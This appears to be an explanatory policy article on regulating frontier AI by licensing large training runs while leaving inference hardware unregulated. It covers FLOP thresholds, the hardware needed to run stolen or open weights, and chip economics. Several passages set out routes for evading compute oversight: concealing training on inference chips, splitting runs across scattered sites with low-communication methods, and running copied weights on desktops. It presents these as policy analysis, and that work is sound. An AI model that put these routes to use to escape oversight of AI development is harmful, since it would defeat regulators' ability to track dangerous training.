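# Governing frontier AI through training compute while inference hardware spreads freely

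## What it means to control training and leave inference free

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware on which it runs. One proposal would license or cap the largest training runs, in which developers create the most capable models, but leave alone the cheaper hardware on which people run existing models. Few companies can afford the largest runs, while many people and firms use the resulting models, so a government that could regulate only training would have far fewer parties to oversee. Whether it can do so depends on how models are made and what it takes to use them.

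### Tokens, weights and FLOP

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that determine which token comes next. During training, computers process an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. The long first run over general text is called pre-training, and developers follow it with further rounds, such as fine-tuning on particular tasks. Inference is the use of the finished model. A computer applies the weights to a prompt and generates an answer one token at a time. This doesn't change the weights, which are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

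Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, so both can be measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total FLOP for a job is different from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second.

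Two rules of thumb give the cost of a language model:

- training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- inference compute per generated token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Active parameters are the weights used to process a given token. Many models use all their weights for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of them. The factor of 2 comes from one multiplication and one addition per active weight. Training runs the same forward pass, then a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6. Both rules leave out some smaller amounts of computation, notably the extra work that very long inputs require.

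Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens requires 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Generating one token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. At the A100's rated speed, the training run would occupy about 1,200 chips for a year, and more in practice, since real runs reach only part of that speed. A 1,000-token answer needs less than a second of arithmetic on one chip at the rated speed. The compute used for the training run would be enough to generate 60 trillion tokens.

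According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, inference for a widely used system can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over the model's life. But a training run needs a great many chips working together on one task for weeks or months, whereas inference can be split into small jobs that run on separate machines, each with its own copy of the weights.

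### Why regulators count training compute

Regulators care about what a model can do, and a rule could in principle refer to that directly, but testers can examine a model only once it exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability, makes this its main argument for counting FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* warns that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone has measured what it can do. Training compute can be estimated before the run starts, because so much money and hardware are at stake that the developer settles the size of the model and the amount of data in advance. The first rule of thumb converts those two figures into FLOP.

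Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used for training. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and a record of chip-hours gives a fair estimate of the computation without revealing the model's design or training data. Capability tests are harder to verify from outside because they have no agreed standard and a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. Heim and Koessler point out that cutting training compute is a less attractive way to evade the rules, since with the same algorithms it makes the model worse.

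Compute is also excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold it, unlike algorithms and data, which can be copied at almost no cost. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole verification scheme on this. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain that governments can track.

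The cost of training keeps the number of regulated firms small. Heim and Koessler estimate the chip cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million. They assume a cheap rental price and leave out staff and failed experiments, so actual costs are higher. University departments and small start-ups stay well below such a threshold at first, but the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with smaller budgets.

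Controlling training compute is useful only if compute is related to danger. The evidence for this relationship comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (its error in predicting text) changes with training compute. Researchers have found that loss falls fairly smoothly as compute increases, but abilities improve less smoothly. During the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. This dispute matters less to a regulator than it might seem, because a model that suddenly gets whole answers right is suddenly useful, even if its underlying ability improved gradually.

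### Thresholds in law and in proposals

A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run, or its developer, falls under a rule. The European Union's threshold is the most developed in law. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. The official consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, leaves the threshold unchanged.

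The EU's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports.

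Governments have disagreed over where to set the threshold. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted it higher to spare their own companies. The Commission can change it without new legislation, and *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's research centre, proposed regular reviews. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission had not committed to an update as of April 2026, although tens of further models were about to cross the threshold.

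A fixed compute threshold should cover more models as the industry grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Its median forecast is that a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year.

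The United States had a federal compute threshold from October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, and to share their safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, covering models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it.

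MIRI's proposed treaty sets a much lower limit, banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring. Post-training, the further training of a model after its main run, would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP so that nobody could make an existing powerful model much more capable. People could keep using models that predate the treaty, even those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute.

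MIRI sets the limits so low because, as it admits, nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, an AI that outdoes people at every intellectual task. By one estimate, better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, and MIRI thinks the real rate is faster. Even at a factor of three, a training run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would match one of about 8 × 10^25 today. The treaty would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well. It remains a proposal, and in a version published that July under the original title, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

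Other treaty designs set widely different compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight designs, but only four name a figure. Those four would prohibit training at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) start as low as 10^21. The people proposing these figures broadly agree on the method, yet their figures span six orders of magnitude, which suggests that the choice depends more on how much risk each of them will accept than on any measurement.

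### A poor proxy, or a first filter

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the model developer Cohere, made the best-known case against training-compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), written for policymakers, argues that compute does not determine capability, because cleaner data, better architectures and improvements after pre-training all raise performance with little or no extra training compute. It adds that risk depends not only on capability but also on a model's training data, its safeguards and where it is used. On this argument, a fixed threshold would burden some harmless large models, miss some dangerous small ones and tempt developers to count their compute in ways that keep them below it.

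Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Cohere cites small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B against Falcon 180B, but this compares parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 180 billion if it is trained on about 22 times as many tokens. Comparing models from different years also mixes the effect of compute with that of better methods. This second point supports Hooker's argument as much as it weakens it, because improving methods make a fixed threshold outdated.

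The objection is stronger for specialised models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that researchers repurposed to search for the most toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. No threshold designed for large language models would have caught it. The lower American threshold for biological data was meant to cover this sort of model, but regulators would find it hard to verify what share of a training set was biological.

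Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They argue that it is still good enough for a threshold that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then determine what the developer has to do about them. The EU's rule fits this description fairly well. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider above 10^25 can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it.

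The reply answers Hooker when crossing the threshold triggers only paperwork and testing, but not when it triggers a ban. MIRI's treaty would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP on the compute count alone, so it has to be defended on the grounds that a mistake could be irreversible and that restrictions on research would keep the relation between compute and capability roughly constant. Licensing falls between these cases because an official who must approve a run before it begins cannot test the finished model, and has to judge from the developer's plan and the capabilities of its smaller predecessors.

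### The regime and what it assumes

This regime adopts only the training controls from these schemes. A company that wants to assemble or rent enough chips for a training run above the threshold needs a licence, and the authority monitors the site through inspections, cloud records and power use. Anyone may buy any quantity of hardware for running finished models, without registration. The EU's law and MIRI's treaty both differ from this. The EU requires notice and evaluation but not permission to train. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (the Nvidia chip that followed the A100), worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, whatever their purpose. Scher and colleagues accept that checking how chips are used could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry. Leaving inference hardware free avoids much of that intrusion,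 which is a large part of its appeal.

Four conditions should hold for the lighter regime to prevent harm. Each can fail in known ways, and most of what follows describes those failures.

1. **Dangerous capability needs a large training run.** This fails if someone can get the capability more cheaply, by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, by modifying a model after its release, or by spending more computation on each answer, a route on which Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found real but diminishing gains.
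2. **Authorities can see large runs.** They may not, if a developer can train on hardware that it bought for inference and spread over many sites.
3. **The weights stay where the developer made them.** Thieves can copy the file, and some developers publish theirs.
4. **Running the weights elsewhere is hard or harmless.** That depends on the price of suitable hardware, on whether a given harm takes one copy of the model or a data center full of them, and on what defences exist by then.

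The four conditions are not equally important. If training a dangerous model takes little compute, or if large runs can be hidden, the licence fails to cover the models it was meant for, and the other conditions cannot make up for that. The conditions on where the weights stay and who can run them can compensate for each other. Cheap hardware does no harm while the weights are secure, and stolen weights are of little use to a thief who cannot run them. A regime that allows inference hardware to be sold freely has no legal means of keeping models hard to run. That depends on the market, where the price of computation keeps falling, so the regime must rely more on keeping the weights secure.

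## What hardware it takes to run a frontier-scale model outside a data center

Memory usually determines whether a machine can run a copied model. The memory must hold all the model's weights at once and deliver them to the processor fast enough to generate text at a useful speed. Developers of open-weight models publish the sizes needed to calculate these requirements.

### Memory for the weights and the context

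The memory that the weights take up depends on their number and on how precisely each one is stored:

- memory for weights, in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

The weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits per weight, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization. Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a model of this size. According to LabIndex's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters are active for each token, and Moonshot distributes it in a 4-bit format.

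The machine also needs memory for the text that the model is working on. For each token, the model computes numbers that it needs again when processing later tokens, and it stores them in the KV cache (for "keys and values") to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and each user needs a separate one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that the cache for the similar Kimi K2.6 takes about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens. At that rate, a context of 128,000 tokens takes about 4.5 GB. For one user, this is small next to 500 GB of weights, but 100 users with contexts of that length need 450 GB more.

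Moonshot keeps the cache this small by compressing it. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 Meta model with a more conventional design, has a fourteenth as many parameters but needs about 330 kB per token at 16 bits, nine times as much.

### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

To generate a token, the processor reads every active weight from memory and does only two operations with each. A modern AI chip can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so with a single user it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Schreiber explains in *Inference Performance from First Principles* that arithmetic speed is the limit when the model reads a prompt, because it processes all the input tokens together and uses each weight many times per fetch.

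The maximum writing speed for one user is therefore:

- tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Comparing Nvidia's H200 chip with the H100 comes close to a controlled test of how memory affects inference, because the H200 has the same processor but more and faster memory. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's article, reports that the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its memory bandwidth is only about 1.4 times the H100's, so part of the gain probably comes from the extra capacity, which lets the chip serve more users at once.

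For the 1-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The weights take 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 500 GB.
2. Each token requires reading 32 × 10^9 × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 16 GB.
3. A machine with a bandwidth of 800 GB/s can do this at most 800 ÷ 16 = 50 times a second, so it generates at most 50 tokens a second.

A long context lowers the maximum speed, because the processor also reads the cache for every token it generates. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it reads 20.5 GB per token instead of 16 GB, and the maximum falls to 39 tokens a second.

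The same machine would be too slow to be useful for a model of this size with an older design. If all 1 trillion weights were active and took 16 bits each, every token would require reading 2,000 GB, which takes 2.5 seconds at 800 GB/s. Quantization to 4 bits makes this four times faster, and the mixture-of-experts design makes it another 31 times faster. Quantization also reduces the memory the weights occupy, but a mixture-of-experts model must still keep all its weights in memory because the next token may need any of them. A small operator therefore wants a machine with a lot of memory, but it can be fairly slow.

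Speculative decoding can exceed the limit. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. Epoch AI estimates a gain of about threefold for the writing stage in well-optimised systems. A single user of a mixture-of-experts model should gain less, since each predicted token may use different experts and add to the weights the processor has to read.

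### The largest open-weight model of late 2026

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model at the end of 2026, in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. It has the same total as Kimi K3, released in July, for which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives 104 billion active parameters. If K3.1 Pro has as many, the figures at 4 bits are:

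- memory for weights: 1,400 GB
- weights read per token: 52 GB
- maximum speed at 800 GB/s: about 15 tokens a second

The actual K3 file is somewhat larger. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, K3 uses the MXFP4 format, which adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 weights. That comes to 4.25 bits per weight, or nearly 1,500 GB if all the weights are stored this way. The context takes up relatively little memory for a model of this size, because 69 of K3's 93 layers use a form of attention whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text.

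The new model needs 2.8 times as much memory as K2.7 Code and reads more than three times as much data per token. Desktop computers did not improve nearly as much in the months between the two releases.

### Four classes of machine

The table gives launch list prices for the gaming GPU and the desktops, the builder's figure for the server, and rough market prices for the eight-GPU nodes. Memory has become much more expensive since late 2025, so the cheap server in particular would now cost more to build.

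| Machine | Price | Memory | Bandwidth | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU (Nvidia RTX 5090) | $2,000 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | Too small for either Kimi model |
| Large-memory desktop (Mac Studio, M3 Ultra) | $9,500 | 512 GB | 0.8 TB/s | Over 20 tokens/s (DeepSeek-V3, 4 bits) |
| Two of these desktops | $19,000 | 1,024 GB | 0.8 TB/s each | 15 tokens/s (Kimi K2 Thinking, 4 bits) |
| Two-processor server with ordinary memory | $6,000 in January 2025 | 768 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 6 to 8 tokens/s (DeepSeek-R1, 8 bits) |
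| Node of eight H200s | about $300,000 | 1,128 GB | 38 TB/s | About 11 coding agents at once |
| Node of eight B300s | about $500,000 | 2,304 GB | 64 TB/s | 512 coding sessions (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |

A gaming GPU has plenty of bandwidth but very little memory. It can hold a model of perhaps 50 billion parameters at 4 bits, and models of that size trail the frontier by some months. Holding the 500 GB of K2.7 Code would take 16 such cards, with almost no room left for context. A single card is still useful in a server. KTransformers, a program from Tsinghua University, uses the card to store the weights that every token needs and the server's ordinary memory to store the experts. In early 2025 its developers reported 8 to 14 tokens a second for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on a server with one 24 GB card.

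The desktop results come from Awni Hannun, then a researcher at Apple. He ran DeepSeek-V3 on one Mac Studio in March 2025 and the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking on two of them that November. In the second test, each machine held half of the model's layers, so they worked in turn and only one machine's memory bandwidth was in use at a time. This setup could generate at most about 50 tokens a second, and he got 15. Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, published the parts list for the $6,000 server. He used it to run DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the server could generate at most about 25 tokens a second, and he got 6 to 8.

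Both results are around 30% of the theoretical maximum. Epoch AI found the same figure when it fitted its model of inference to 111 test runs on Nvidia's data-center chips. At 30% of the maximum, four Mac Studios working in turn, costing about $38,000 in total, could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro and generate about 5 tokens a second. People read at about that speed, but a long reasoning problem that needs 50,000 tokens would take almost three hours.

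Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough for K2.7 Code with 140 GB to spare for context. K3.1 Pro does not fit on eight H100s or eight H200s, and needs either two linked H200 nodes or one node of B300s. Operators who want the speed of these GPUs can rent them instead of buying. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes an H100 rents for $2 an hour, so eight would cost $16 an hour.

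In theory, a node of eight H200s could generate 2,400 tokens a second for one user of K2.7 Code, but no real system comes close. The chips have to exchange partial results several times in each of the model's layers, and these delays add up. In Erdil's model, adding chips first speeds up an answer but eventually slows it down, because the communication delay grows while the saving from splitting up the weights shrinks. Epoch AI estimates these fixed delays at about 5 milliseconds per step, which alone keeps a single user below 200 tokens a second unless the system uses speculative decoding. The main advantage of expensive hardware is that it can serve more users.

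### What quantization costs in quality

Rounding the weights to fewer bits introduces errors. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2025), Kurtic, Marques and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on quantized versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format caused practically no loss of accuracy, and well-tuned 8-bit integers lowered accuracy by 1 to 3%. Storing only the weights at 4 bits, while doing the arithmetic at higher precision, did about as well as 8-bit integers. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), Liu, Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models that reason at length, and found a serious risk of lower accuracy below 4 bits.

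Quantization hurts performance more on long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, measured an average performance loss of about 0.8% at 8 bits, but losses of up to 59% with some 4-bit methods on some tasks. The losses varied widely with the method and the model, so a quantized copy that does well on short questions may not handle a long document or a large body of code.

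These studies tested models compressed after training. By 2026, however, Moonshot was releasing K2.7 Code and K3 in 4-bit formats, so running them at 4 bits loses nothing compared with the released version. Compression losses would matter to someone who reduced K3.1 Pro to 2 bits to fit it into 700 GB, or who had a closed model's 16-bit weights and needed to shrink them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading closed models, so any claim about the hardware a thief would need to run one is an estimate. Epoch AI guesses at model size from prices. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for output from GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6. If half of OpenAI's price was margin and Moonshot sold close to cost, GPT-5.5 would be significantly larger than K2.6. If cost also rose in direct proportion to size, GPT-5.5 would have nearly 4 trillion parameters and take up nearly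 2,000 GB at 4 bits per parameter. This estimate is very rough, because cost also depends on active parameters, chips and software. A thief would also need software that implements the model's unpublished design.

### Why a data center produces tokens more cheaply

A processor that has fetched a weight for one user can apply it to other users' tokens at almost no extra cost. Serving many requests together is called batching. Erdil gives the basic relation for a model that uses all its weights and short contexts:

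- time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)
- chip time per token = time per token ÷ b

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, C the chip's speed in FLOP per second and b the number of requests in the batch. The first term is the time to read the weights, which does not depend on b, and the second is the time for the arithmetic. As long as reading takes longer than the arithmetic, doubling the batch halves the chip time per token without slowing any request. The two terms are equal at b = p × C ÷ (2 × B), or about 300 requests for an H100 working at 8 bits. Beyond that point, a larger batch slows every request without reducing the chip time per token.

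Mixture-of-experts models need still larger batches. For each token, K2.7 Code uses 8 of the 384 experts in each layer, or about 2%. If the choices were random, a batch of 32 users would use about half of the experts and a batch of 100 almost 90%. The processor then has to read nearly the whole model at every step, while each expert still handles only a few tokens. Using only a few experts per token makes a private machine practical for one person, but it helps much less when others share the machine. As Schreiber notes, splitting the experts among many chips also requires constant traffic between them, which can become the bottleneck.

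Epoch AI calculated how throughput changes with the number of simultaneous users for a GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack of 72 linked chips, running Kimi K2.6 on requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In theory, the rack produces roughly 1,100 tokens a second for a single user and about 640,000 for 870 users, the point at which throughput stops rising. Allowing for real-world inefficiency reduces the higher figure to about 400,000. Two Mac Studios produce 15 tokens a second. Even if the rack costs $4 million, it generates over 100 times as many tokens per dollar of hardware as the Mac Studios.

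Measurements show the same trade-off between total output and speed per user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, published in November. With five simultaneous requests, the system generated 804 tokens a second in total, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 tokens a second, about 60 times as many, but each user got only 32 and could wait more than nine seconds for the first token.

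Providers' prices reflect these economies. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for K2.6. Two Mac Studios running continuously at 15 tokens a second produce 1.3 million tokens a day, which would cost about $5 from Moonshot. At that rate, it would take ten years to recover the price of the machines, counting only output tokens and ignoring electricity. Someone who could buy the same service from a provider would therefore choose private hardware for reasons other than cost, such as keeping data confidential or avoiding the provider's monitoring.

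A private operator with many users can do much better. *How llm-d makes the most of the hardware you already have* (Hess, 2026) describes how IBM Research and Red Hat ran an open model with 753 billion parameters on H100s for thousands of coding agents, at a fifth to a tenth of the price of commercial services. Having thousands of users rather than one makes the important difference, and a large company can have that many on its own hardware.

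### Long agent tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It uses about 15 times as many tokens per request as a chat, according to figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter cited in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), an article on Nvidia's blog. At each step, the agent's context grows by whatever it has just written or read. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agentic work now dominates commercial inference.

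Long contexts make batching less effective. Users in a batch can share each read of the model's weights, but each needs a separate cache and separate arithmetic for a long prompt. In Epoch AI's calculation, lengthening the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens reduces the useful batch from about 870 users to 130.

Data centers still widen their lead, because smaller machines lose even more. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports results from a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmark replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can support at an acceptable speed. On a large open model, a 72-chip GB300 rack supported 57.5 agents per chip and an H200 system supported 1.4, a 41-fold difference. NVIDIA claims that the same rack does up to 80 times as much work per megawatt as an eight-H200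 node on Kimi K3, compared with up to 15 times on the smaller DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are NVIDIA's own best-case figures, but the larger gap for K3 makes sense because its weights do not fit in a single H200 node.

Much of the difference comes from having somewhere to keep old context. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on one node with eight B300 chips. When the node could keep context only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its prompt processing reprocessed text from earlier in the session. Adding a shared store on solid-state drives multiplied the same chips' output by 3.7. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the result.

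These tests all compare one kind of data-center hardware with another, but a calculation for a desktop supports the same conclusion. To read 128,000 tokens, a model with 32 billion active parameters needs at least 2 × 32 × 10^9 × 128,000 FLOP, or about 8 × 10^15. A Mac Studio performs about 30 trillion FLOP a second, so it would take four and a half minutes at full speed, and longer once the extra work for long inputs is included. A single GB200 chip could do the same work in about a second.

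How much this matters depends on how much work the operator wants done. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Meta's employees each used an average of about 1 million output tokens a day. Two Mac Studios could just about generate that many for one employee if the machines ran around the clock and spent little time processing input.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Chip speed in FLOP per second is a poor guide to inference performance because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026. The index estimates how much work a chip can do on a fixed set of inference tasks and expresses the result in units of one GB300.

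The index gives very different results from a count of FLOP. Nexithon Technologies reports that it rates a GB300 at about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agent work, although the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Part of the difference comes from the connections between chips. A chip in a 72-chip GB300 rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of one in an eight-chip B300 node, even though both use the same generation of silicon. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that when Epoch applied the index to chip sales, it found that the world's capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in FLOP had grown 2.6-fold.

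The index is a model's estimate for particular tasks, and the ranking of chips can change with the task. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark paper from researchers in Edinburgh and London, observes that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that statistics on high-bandwidth memory miss Groq's chips, which have no separate memory of that kind but move data at 150 TB/s within the chip.

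The choice of measure affects how much inference a hardware limit allows. The 16-H100 limit in MIRI's proposed treaty would allow about six B300s if officials counted 8-bit FLOP per second. By Epoch's index, those six chips could do as much agent work as roughly 80 H100s.

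## How inference hardware can be put to work for training

A regime that licenses training but lets anyone buy inference hardware must be able to tell training hardware from inference hardware. Most data-center chips do both jobs. A company could use a room of H200s to answer customers one week and to train a new model the next, changing only the software. An authority could still try to distinguish the two by chip design, because training makes heavier demands on memory, arithmetic and the links between chips.

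### What training demands of a chip

Running a model takes the weights and a cache. Training it also takes a gradient for every weight, which is a number showing which way and how strongly to change it, and the records kept by the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight. In a standard 16-bit setup, each parameter needs:

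- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that tiny changes do not vanish in rounding
- 8 bytes for the two running averages

Training takes a total of 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with half a byte for inference at 4 bits. A model with 1 trillion parameters therefore needs 16 TB for training and 0.5 TB for inference. One node of eight H200s can run the model, but training needs the memory of 15 such nodes, not counting the intermediate results that the backward pass uses.

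This rules out desktops and single servers, but not a company that serves a model to the public, which owns far more than 15 nodes. Training programs divide the 16 TB among all the chips, so no single chip needs an unusual amount of memory.

Links between chips are a bigger obstacle. In ordinary training, groups of chips process different pieces of text and combine their gradients after every step. A long run has tens of thousands of steps or more. The gradients for 1 trillion parameters come to 2 TB. A single 400-gigabit link, the standard in modern data centers, carries that in 40 seconds, and a data center has many such links working in parallel. A 100-megabit household connection would take 44 hours.

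Training also depends more on arithmetic speed than inference does, because each training step processes millions of tokens at once. A chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory is therefore good at inference but poor at training. Nvidia made such a chip in response to American export rules.

### Nvidia's H20

The United States cut China off from high-end chips such as the A100 in October 2022 and broadened the rules a year later, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits. At 16 bits it performs 148 trillion FLOP per second, about 15% of the H100's speed. Its memory bandwidth is 4 TB/s, about 20% more than the H100's, and Nvidia kept the H100's fast links between chips. An H20 should generate text for a single user slightly faster than an H100, but it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in training.

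A buyer with enough money can make up for slow chips by buying more of them. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2025. If each chip cost $20,000, that was 230,000 chips, with the combined computing speed of about 34,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 weeks. Training required more chips and electricity because of the H20's design, but the design could not keep a large buyer below any threshold now in law.

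In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China needed a licence, and in July it assured the company that sales could resume. It granted licences in August, but they brought in only about $60 million in revenue, according to NVIDIA's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026. In January 2026 the government began case-by-case reviews of applications to export the H200. That chip has the full arithmetic speed of the H100, so the export rules no longer separated training chips from inference chips.

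Nvidia has since stopped these sales too. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, but that its interim chief executive said in November it was no longer shipping them. The H20 is a Hopper chip, so the halt presumably covers it. The Chinese government had also been holding back imports, leaving around 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong.

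Some chip designs can hardly train models at all, so if they took over inference, an inspector could recognise inference hardware by its design. An analog chip stores each weight as an electrical property of a memory cell and multiplies by passing a current through it, while a photonic chip multiplies with light. Both are too imprecise for the many tiny corrections that training requires. A chip with the weights fixed in its circuitry cannot change them at all. But these designs would also make each copy of a model cheaper to run, because they avoid much of the work of moving weights out of memory, and cheaper copies make a leaked model more dangerous. Chips with fixed weights are a partial exception, since a thief would need a chip factory to put stolen weights on them.

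### Training across scattered sites

A developer without a licence for one large site could train across many small ones. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an early essay on this problem, considered rules that would make data centers identify any customer using more than a set amount of compute. An evader would then know exactly how much compute it could use at each data center without being identified. The essay left open whether training could be split this way across different owners' sites or different types of chip.

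Researchers have since removed much of the technical difficulty, as Rahman (2026) shows in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from MIRI. The main family of methods is called DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training, and it works like this:

1. Every site gets a full copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for a number of steps without contacting the others.
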